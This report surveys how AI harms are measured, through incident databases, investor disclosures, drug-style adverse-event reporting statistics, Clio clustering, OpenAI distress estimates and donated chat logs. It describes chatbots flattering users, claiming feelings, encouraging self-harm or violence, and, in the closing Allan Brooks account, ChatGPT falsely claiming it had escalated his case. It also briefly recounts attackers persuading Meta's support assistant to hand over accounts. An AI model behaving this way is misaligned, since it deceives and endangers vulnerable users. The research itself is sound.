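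Lawsuits may explain part of the difference. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that a lawsuit gives a journalist a clear story, named people and documents to quote. Families are also more likely to sue after a death than after a few difficult months. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of the 71 articles, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so the count is weak evidence that it is more dangerous than others.

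The articles contained little independent evidence about the person's health. Of the 61 articles with information on their main evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on the family's testimony, seven on a lawsuit and only one on a police or medical report. More than half of the 71 articles did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. Journalists often can't get private medical records, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean the stories were wrong, but it leaves readers with little basis for judging the chatbot's effect.

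The articles often described the chatbot's role more cautiously than the evidence might suggest, using "alleged" in 33 cases and "caused" in only five. Researchers turning these articles into database entries would have to preserve that caution, because a title like "Chatbot causes suicide" would overstate what most of the journalists reported.

### What the records are good for

One well-documented entry can establish that a kind of failure has happened. In April 2026, for example, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Another company building an assistant to reset passwords can read the entry and try the same trick on its own system, without knowing how common such attacks are. The database's founders had this use in mind, and it works even if the database has missed most other incidents.

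The databases are also independent of the developers, so a company can dispute an entry but can't decide which incidents the public can read about. Companies seldom publish their own failures, and where laws require them to report serious incidents, the reports usually go to the authorities rather than the public. Many entries cite court documents, which may include messages or internal records that a journalist could not have obtained otherwise. Anyone can check whether an entry's sources support it.

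Researchers can also use the records to study how companies behave. In the United States, public companies must warn investors of important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and may be legally liable if they mislead them. Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They had language models sort their 9,001 incidents, and the warnings in 18,229 filings by 328 companies, into 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples of both and mostly agreed with the models.

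For 1,901 incidents, the company had made filings both before and after the event. In half of these, it had not warned of that type of risk in either filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet, Google's owner, did not mention that type of risk in its filings. In the case of the student whom Gemini told to die, Alphabet had already warned investors about "harmful content".

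Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. People can sue over discrimination or a loss of privacy, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Companies also leave out some harms to users. Tesla warns investors that people may rely too much on its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclose little about the similar risk with their chatbots. In their filings, the companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents.

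Incident databases suit this question because the researchers could start from recorded incidents and check what each company had told its investors, without knowing how many people use each product. The databases' gaps still affect the answer, since the figure of one half covers only reported incidents. If newspapers covered slow harms as thoroughly as car crashes, the share of incidents without a warning to investors might well be higher.

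The study also used a loose standard for matching warnings to incidents, which favored companies. For example, it counted Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" as a warning about its Bing chatbot inventing facts. With a stricter standard, it would have found even fewer warnings. The study also leaves out 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC. That excludes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which appeared in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The results therefore provide little evidence about how openly OpenAI discusses its risks.

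## How can many separate reports be turned into evidence?

Most entries in AI incident databases come from a journalist or a court, and an editor has to judge each event separately. Drug regulators instead invite anyone to report a suspicion, knowing that many will be wrong, and look for patterns across thousands of reports. Researchers have proposed doing the same for AI systems and worked out some of the statistics.

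### What drug regulators do with suspicions

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker usually tests it on a few thousand people, so a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably not appear. Regulators therefore also rely on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and others report reactions they suspect a drug caused. Britain started its Yellow Card Scheme for health professionals in 1964, after women who had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had children with birth defects. Patients have been able to report directly since October 2005.

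People who send in a Yellow Card do not have to prove that the drug caused the harm. Reports have become more common over the years, and *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*, an analysis of Yellow Card data, attributes this partly to greater awareness of the scheme. The paper therefore compares percentages instead of raw numbers.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

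Doctors do not reliably report the worst reactions either. In general practice, a median of 95 per cent of all reactions and 80 per cent of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, the median was 95 per cent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of the cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had filed reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

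As with police records of crime, no single multiplier can convert the number of reports into the true total. A hundred reports represent about 560 reactions if 82 per cent go unreported, but 5,000 if 98 per cent do.

Patients can supply some of the missing reports, but regulators need to know whether these add anything to what professionals send. In *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) compared all the Yellow Cards from the first two years in which patients could submit them.

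| | Patients | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Median number of suspected reactions per report | 3 | 2 |
| Median number of words describing the reaction | 45 | 15 |
| Reports with at least one reaction classed as serious (%) | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| Reaction led to a hospital stay (%) | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| Reaction caused death (%) | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Median days from reaction to report | 104 | 28 |

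The dates were missing from more than 60 per cent of patients' reports, so the last row is uncertain. But the two groups clearly reported different problems. Only 10.6 per cent of the drug and reaction combinations in the data appeared in reports from both groups.

Avery and colleagues also closely read a sample of 230 reports from patients and 179 from professionals. Patients described the effect on their lives in 47 per cent of their reports, while professionals did so in 12 per cent. Some patients described panic, suicidal thoughts or sensations like electric shocks. This fits the earlier finding that patients are better placed than doctors to report nausea and exhaustion.

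Patients also gave details that help show whether the drug caused the reaction. In the sample, 61 per cent said the reaction had followed the drug, 26 per cent said it had improved when they stopped taking it, and 7 per cent said it had come back when they started again. A reaction that stops and returns with the drug is better evidence of cause than timing alone. A chatbot user could make the same observation about sleep or compulsive use. This would work less well for Martin's suspicion of his colleagues, because a false belief doesn't go away when someone stops using the chatbot.

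### Comparing shares of reports

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, let alone how many had a reaction. But they can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. This pattern is called disproportionality, and a simple measure of it is the proportional reporting ratio. To calculate the ratio for an AI system, an analyst would sort reports into four groups.

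| | Reports of the harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| System A | a | b |
| Other systems | c | d |

The ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

Suppose that an agency has 400 reports about chatbot A, of which 40 describe someone cutting off their family. It also has 3,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 60 describe this. The ratio is

(40 / 400) / (60 / 3,000) = 10% / 2% = 5.

Chance alone could have produced a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

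√(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)),

which here is about 0.2 and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.4 to 7.4. If the agency had only 40 reports about chatbot A, of which four described the harm, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from 1.9 to 13.

The interval does not account for publicity. Suppose a newspaper ran a story about a family torn apart by chatbot A, and 20 of the 40 people would not have written in without it. Removing their reports leaves 20 out of 380, or 5.3 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. All 20 reports may be true, and the story may have helped these people recognise what had happened. The agency would remove their reports only because people harmed by other chatbots had no such prompt, which makes the comparison unfair. In practice, the agency would rarely know which reports to remove.

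The formula doesn't include the number of users, so the ratio would be the same whether chatbot A had one million users or a hundred million. The figures 5 and 2.6 therefore aren't rates of harm among users, and they don't mean that chatbot A is 5 or 2.6 times as dangerous as the others.

The ratio can also change when the number of unrelated reports changes. If the company fixes a billing fault and 200 complaints about billing disappear, the share becomes 40 out of 200 and the ratio doubles to 10, even though the chatbot treats people as it did before. Someone who wanted to protect the company could lower the ratio by adding 400 trivial complaints to the original 400, which would reduce the share to 40 out of 800 and the ratio to 2.5.

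If every chatbot causes a harm equally often, the ratio will be close to 1 however common the harm is. Flattery could be such a harm, since most chatbots flatter people to some degree. Disproportionality is better at finding a product that differs from its competitors.

Avery and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test whether patients' reports helped the regulator. They counted statistical signals, which are drug-reaction pairs that appeared disproportionately often. Professionals' reports alone produced 1,939 signals and patients' reports alone 649. Combining the two sets produced 508 signals that neither had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared.

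Adding patients' reports to professionals' reports can hide a signal, because it changes the comparison. Suppose that professionals mention dizziness in 12 of 200 reports about one drug and in 60 of 3,000 reports about others, a ratio of 3. Patients mention dizziness more often overall, but in only 4 of 100 reports about this drug, compared with 90 of 1,000 about others. When the two sets are combined, the shares are 16 of 300 and 150 of 4,000, and the ratio falls to 1.4. A regulator that investigates ratios of 2 or more would then ignore this drug. Analysing the two sets separately as well as together would avoid the problem but would also produce more false leads.

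Combining patients' reports with professionals' reports was probably worthwhile for the Yellow Card Scheme. The combined data produced 47 signals of serious reactions that were not in the drugs' official product information, though eight such signals from the professionals' data disappeared. But when assessors examined a sample of individual reports, they usually judged the link to the drug no more than "possible", whoever had sent the report. Avery and colleagues did not track whether the regulator acted on the new signals, and they listed this first among their questions for further research.

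### A reporting scheme for one AI system

A position paper by Dai and colleagues proposes aggregated individual reporting, which would bring this approach to AI. People report their experiences with a particular AI system, and an organisation combines the reports as they arrive and acts when it sees certain patterns. Each scheme covers only one system, unlike an incident database. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI that meets their definition and is in mainstream use. They illustrate the idea with one project they have studied and two invented cases.

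| System | Who reports | What they send | Pattern that would lead to action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool that writes up medical appointments (studied) | Health workers | Comments, the tool's text and their corrections to it | Errors that matter clinically, such as mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule | The hospital warns its staff and tells the tool's maker |
| Bank's loan algorithm (invented) | Loan applicants | Personal characteristics and a claim of discrimination | One group suffers a disproportionate share of the harm | A non-profit gathers evidence for a lawsuit |
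| ChatGPT (invented) | Users | The conversation and comments | A new version flatters people dangerously | OpenAI restores the earlier version |

A scheme could also accept reports from friends and relatives, so Martin's sister could submit one even if he would not. It could let people describe several weeks of conversation instead of a single reply, which a case like his would need.

Choosing who runs the scheme involves a trade-off. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organisation can take its findings to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what people tell it and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise in 2021 and no longer exists.

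Dai and colleagues argue that combining reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying the complaints together. By contrast, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, pooled reports from people who regretted watching videos that YouTube had recommended. It found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English, which no single viewer could have known. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

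Social media can crudely combine reports, because people repost complaints that match their own experience. Dai and colleagues suggest that this helped get the flattering GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines as individual stories but did not lead to a comparable public correction. A funny screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea is easier to share than three months of Martin's conversations, which may explain the difference. This explanation is speculative, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were also a harder problem than a faulty update.

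An open scheme would attract false reports as well as true ones. Crowds sometimes "review bomb" a product, flooding it with bad reviews because they are angry about something else, and a competitor could do the same. A report can also be genuine but misleading. Some of the people who posted ChatGPT's worst replies in April 2025 had set out to provoke them. Many people with real problems may never hear of the scheme. In a 2009 survey, part of the study by Avery and colleagues, only 8.5 per cent of British adults had heard of the Yellow Card Scheme, which was then about 45 years old.

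Dai and colleagues reply that nobody will know how serious these problems are until someone builds and studies a reporting scheme. In the meantime, they suggest that its operators could check a subset of reports, pay for reports that identify a real problem, or use statistical methods to estimate how reporting differs between groups. Checking a subset seems the most practical option for chatbots. A developer could confirm that a conversation took place, and someone reading it could see whether the user had tried to provoke the reply. It would be much harder to confirm what happened afterwards, such as the user no longer speaking to his sister. Payment could make this problem worse by rewarding people who invent such consequences.

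### Testing whether one group reports too often

Some harms fall mainly on one kind of user. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the affected groups from reports, by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

Suppose people under 18 make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users. The developer decides to raise an alarm if they appear to send more than 15 per cent of reports, one and a half times their share of users. The developer wants to check after every new report so that it can act quickly.

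This is a problem for ordinary statistical tests, which assume that the analyst decides in advance when to look at the data. A 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to a single look. If she looks after every report and stops at the first positive result, she has many more chances of getting a false alarm. Testing dozens of groups at once adds to the risk.

One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from someone under 18. The developer sets the odds so that the game is exactly fair if under-18s send 15 per cent of reports. For one size of bet, her money is multiplied by 1.425 when a report comes from an under-18 and by 0.925 when it doesn't. If the true share is 15 per cent, the average multiplier is

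0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1,

so she can expect neither to gain nor to lose. If the true share is lower, she will lose on average.

If a game is fair or worse for the gambler, the chance that she ever turns £1 into £200 is at most 1 in 200, however long she plays. The developer can therefore check her winnings after every report without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If it runs a separate game for each of 20 groups and raises an alarm whenever a gambler reaches £200, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 × 1/200, or 10 per cent.

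If under-18s actually send 30 per cent of reports, the gambler typically reaches £200 after about 100 reports. If they send 20 per cent, she needs more than 600. The real method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive, which usually makes it faster than a badly chosen fixed bet. Dai, Gradu and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that count each group's reports and raise an alarm when the count is far enough above the limit. One is more cautious than the betting method, and the other is faster but gives only approximate protection against false alarms.

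A true alarm shows that a group sends more than its share of reports, but it does not show why. The size of the excess depends on two things:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harm in the group divided by the number per harm overall. If a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and nobody thinks it reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, its relative risk is at least

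1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

The developer has to assume the figure of 1.25, because reports alone cannot reveal it.

By the same equation, if a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but sends half as many reports per harm, the two effects cancel and the test will probably never flag the group. Suppose people who have become deluded report a tenth as readily as other users. Their share of reports would exceed 1.5 times their share of users only if they suffered more than 15 times the average rate of harm. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a group is safe, particularly when the harm makes people less likely to complain.

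The method also requires the developer to know each group's share of users. This is easier than knowing the total number of people harmed, and the developer probably has a reasonable idea of its users' countries and ages. It is much less likely to know how many of them have had a psychotic episode, so it could not run the test for the group that includes Martin.

False reports are a more serious threat to this test than the guarantee against false alarms might suggest. If someone submitted 15 invented reports from teenagers as soon as the scheme opened, the gambler's £1 would grow to

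1.425¹⁵ ≈ £203,

and the developer would get an alarm. The guarantee assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people, whereas a coordinated campaign sends many at once. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say that the method can work under looser assumptions, but they also state that it cannot guarantee that reports reflect real harm. Someone would need to read the 15 reports before changing the product.

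The researchers tried the test on real reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports from patients, health professionals and manufacturers. Covid-19 vaccines slightly raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in young men. The researchers took the myocarditis reports in the order they had arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex.

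With a limit of twice each group's share of vaccinated people, the betting method identified men aged 18 to 29 first, on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It identified boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With a limit of three times that share, the dates moved to 5 April and 15 May. Studies that established the pattern came later and used more data.

The test benefited from hindsight because the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the reaction to look for, although they argue that doctors' case reports in early 2021 would have pointed to it. They also had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were male by the share in each age band. Once doctors had heard about myocarditis in young men, they may have looked for it more carefully in those patients, which would have increased the group's share of reports. Even so, the method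 identified groups that later research confirmed.

The other trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. An earlier investigation had found racial disparities in who got a loan, even among applicants with manageable debts. Dai, Gradu and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and simulated three patterns of reporting by rejected applicants. The table shows the betting method's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

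| Who tends to report a refusal | Reports needed, limit of 1.2 times | True relative risk of first group found | Reports needed, limit of 1.8 times | True relative risk of first group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

One of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425 had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Raising the limit slightly greatly increased the number of reports needed, so the researchers recommend starting with a low limit and raising it later, which the method allows.

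The groups that the betting method found suffered more refusals, even when most reports came from people with high debts, whose refusals did not count as harms. The theory had not guaranteed this. With that pattern of reporting, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so a limit of 1.2 guaranteed a relative risk of at least 1.2 / 2.7, or 0.44, and the group could have been safer than average. The fastest method went wrong in one set of runs, which used a limit of 1.6 and the same pattern of reporting. The first group it found had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so it was raising alarms about groups with almost no extra harm.

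### Correcting for growth, delay and publicity

An analyst can compare shares without knowing how many people use a system, but the comparison doesn't show whether a harm is becoming more common. To find that out, the analyst needs to correct the number of reports for everything else that changes over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes methods that health agencies use to follow epidemics with incomplete data and applies them to the AI Incident Database, whose entries have already passed the six filters between a harm and a public record.

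Their model corrects for delay, exposure and publicity. It estimates how many recent incidents have yet to enter the database. If 60 per cent of incidents normally enter within a month, 30 entries for last month suggest that about 50 incidents occurred. The model divides the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven, to correct for exposure. It also uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from greater public attention. This last correction could also remove part of a real increase, because people search for a harm more when it becomes more common.

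The model then assigns each month to one of six phases: no recorded incidents, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, persistent problems that are under control, persistent problems that are not, and finally rare incidents under effective control. This is meant to let a government respond to a phase without knowing the exact number of harms, as governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Abraham and colleagues checked the results for self-driving cars against California's records, which allow an unusually good comparison. The state requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven. The database held 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with never more than four in a month. While the two sources overlapped, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

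The two sources hardly agreed. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers allowed for a two-month delay. Their phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, lower than the average of 0.19 for childhood records and adults' memories of maltreatment. The pattern changed at five points in the state's data, and only two of those changes appeared in the database.

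This disagreement arises partly because the two sources cover different crashes. The database included Tesla crashes, in which a human driver was supposed to be supervising, and incidents outside California, such as a fatal Uber crash in 2018. It also records crashes that make the news, whereas California's reports include minor ones. The check also did not test the full model. Mileage figures covered only December 2020 to November 2024, and the researchers did not correct for publicity because they judged that bursts of news about car crashes were too brief to matter. The result shows that the database could not replace California's records for this purpose, but it is weaker evidence about how well the corrections would work with better data.

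The mileage figures illustrate why exposure matters. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that growing use accounted for the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and could easily be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues accept that their model cannot determine the phase by itself, so they propose that experts combine it with what they know about the technology. As an example, they read the incident reports and identified the main changes in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion by 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Their reading is sensible, but they already knew the industry's history. They did not ask independent experts to classify the months without seeing California's figures, so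 they have not validated the expert method either.

The other example, deepfakes, has no official count to check the model against. The model used 296 incidents reported in the news, and estimated exposure from how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. In the model's estimate, risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and stayed high for 43 months. This result held when the model's settings changed, so it is less likely to be an accident of one setting, but every version relied on the same incidents and the same rough measure of exposure.

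Even naming the phase required judgement. Under the model's six-phase rules, deepfakes after March 2022 counted as a persistent problem under control. Abraham and colleagues called the problem uncontrolled instead, because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but a government that relied on their label would be relying mainly on their knowledge of deepfakes rather than the calculation.

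Abraham and colleagues mention emotional manipulation and unsafe advice from mental health chatbots as harms their model could track, but they test neither. Both would be harder to track than car crashes, because companies hold the usage figures and a harm that develops slowly has no clear date from which to measure reporting delays.

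## What do conversation logs add to what users say?

If Martin complained about his chatbot, he would have to summarise three months of conversation from memory, and his sister would have to describe chats she had never read. The logs would show exactly what the chatbot wrote. A developer can analyse the logs from its own system, which include conversations with people who would never complain. Users can also donate their conversations to researchers, usually because they already think something went wrong.

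### Sorting a million conversations

Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio first records features of each conversation. Ordinary software counts the turns, and a model answers questions such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. For one of Martin's evening conversations, the answer might be "advice on tension with colleagues".

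Clio then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means groups the answers by these numbers. It places a set number of centre points among the answers, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Martin's chat would probably be grouped with thousands of others about difficult colleagues.

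Next, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, since a description of a tiny group might identify someone. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group from a sample, again without private details. Another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups from general to specific so that analysts can browse them on a kind of map.

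To test the sorting, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. But the test measured how well Clio sorts chats by topic, and a chatbot can mislead someone on any topic.

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same subject. Each request was allowed, but together they exposed a coordinated network, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Martin's evenings also look harmless one at a time, but his pattern runs through one account over three months. Clio groups similar chats, so it would put his questions about insomnia, his record of slights and his quarrel with his sister into three different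 groups.

Clio can also miss rare harms. Suppose that in 1 in 50,000 conversations a chatbot confirms someone's false belief that colleagues are plotting against him. A sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 of these. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 as an example of the smallest group allowed. With that minimum, Clio would discard them. A sample of ten million would contain about 200 and cost roughly $4,900 to analyse. Even then, the 200 would form their own group only if the model had identified the false belief in each one. If it had described them as "advice on tension with colleagues", they would be grouped with ordinary complaints about work.

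Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and that it covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards. They recommend combining it with user surveys and other research.

### Counting signs of distress

A developer can also decide in advance what to look for and have a model check each conversation for it. Sharma and colleagues did this for disempowerment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress or attachment. The last column of the table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, because TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports more than 800 million.

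| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users (%) | Share of messages (%) | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 0.05 (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.2 million |

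OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from worrying use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model to the detriment of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its guide to mental health also covers milder signs, including isolated delusions. But the published figure of 0.07 per cent covers only possible emergencies, so it might not include Martin, who goes to work and writes calmly about his colleagues.

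The same person can appear in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if everyone in the smaller groups is also in the largest, to 0.37 per cent, if nobody is counted twice. OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change substantially as its methods and users change.

It also warns about false alarms, which matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 250 people in a million show real signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag

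250 × 0.8 + 999,750 / 2,000 ≈ 200 + 500 = 700 people,

or 0.07 per cent. The true share would be 0.025 per cent, and five out of seven flagged users would have no such signs. A detector that missed most real cases could make the estimate too low instead. OpenAI's post does not give its detector's error rates, so readers can't tell which way the estimate is likely to be wrong.

Even a perfect count of distress would not measure the harm caused by ChatGPT. People had suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes before chatbots existed, and some people who have them now write about them to ChatGPT. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she wants to die counts towards the 0.15 per cent, even if she then calls the helpline it recommends and is safer because of the conversation. Someone whom a chatbot has slowly turned against his family may never write anything that looks like an emergency, and so would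 be missing from all three rows. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm.

Researchers also need to know how the chatbot replied to judge its part. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65 per cent in conversations about difficult mental health issues and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. It does not say how common such replies were before the update. A 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent of replies to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

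In OpenAI's published tests on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that its test error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so other clinicians might have counted a noticeably different number of bad replies.

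### What 19 people's logs contained

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to donate their conversations for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. *DelusionEval* used the same number of messages for its replays but gives the number of people as 18. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82 because some were very long.

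From September 2025 to January 2026, the team ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, advertising it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. Journalists referred some participants, and relatives supplied some of the logs. One of the 19 users had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot, so no interview or survey could have included that person.

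The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 53 items to look for, which they narrowed to 28 with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. These included a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each item. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but items about harm required a 9.

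To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing its answers. The model's agreement with the majority of human raters (kappa 0.57) was almost as high as the raters' agreement with one another (0.61). All the raters were on the team and knew the definitions well, so outsiders would probably have agreed less.

Two researchers also read every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide but only 82 of 133 for violence. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been more than 60 per cent too high. The researchers could not find messages the model had missed this way, such as indirect references to suicide.

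The paper puts the share of the chatbot's messages in the logs that were flattering at more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Its definition of flattery is broad and includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does. It is more worrying that in 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. It told one user that an idea of his was the kind that becomes worth billions.

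The chatbot implied in 21.2 per cent of its messages that it was conscious or had feelings, and it did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. This doesn't show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations, because someone enjoying a conversation may both express affection and keep talking.

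After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent. In 9.9 per cent, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3 and 17 per cent. The second may be a slip, because it is so close to the figure for discouraging violence.

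### What a log can confirm

When users told the Human Line Project that a chatbot had encouraged harm, researchers could not check the claim. With a log, they could have read the chatbot's message and judged for themselves. A log also shows who raised an idea first, which people may misremember months later.

A chat log is less useful for confirming what happened outside the chat. For some of the 19 participants, journalists had investigated the events described in the chats and confirmed that they took place. Moore, Anthis and colleagues also say that many of the participants were interviewed in a separate study, and that the interviews matched their logs. A match between an interview and a log is good evidence that a participant is honest about the chats, but it adds less about outside events for which the participant is the only source.

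A donated log can lack information that the developer has. The researchers could not tell which model nine participants had used, so nobody could test a suspected fault in their logs on the same version. A donor may also have deleted conversations or chosen which ones to share.

The 19 logs can't show how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. For the same reason, the logs don't show which chatbot behaviors are dangerous. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19, but the study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm. If 18 of 19 logs from such a group also contained these claims, the claims would do little to distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones. If only two did, developers would have good reason to investigate the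 claims urgently.

### Allan Brooks's complaint

Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in 2025 believing he was helping to save the world. He later let Steven Adler, who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, analyse his ChatGPT conversations, which ran to more than a million words. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

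When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he doubted this and asked again, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later, he asked for an update, and it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

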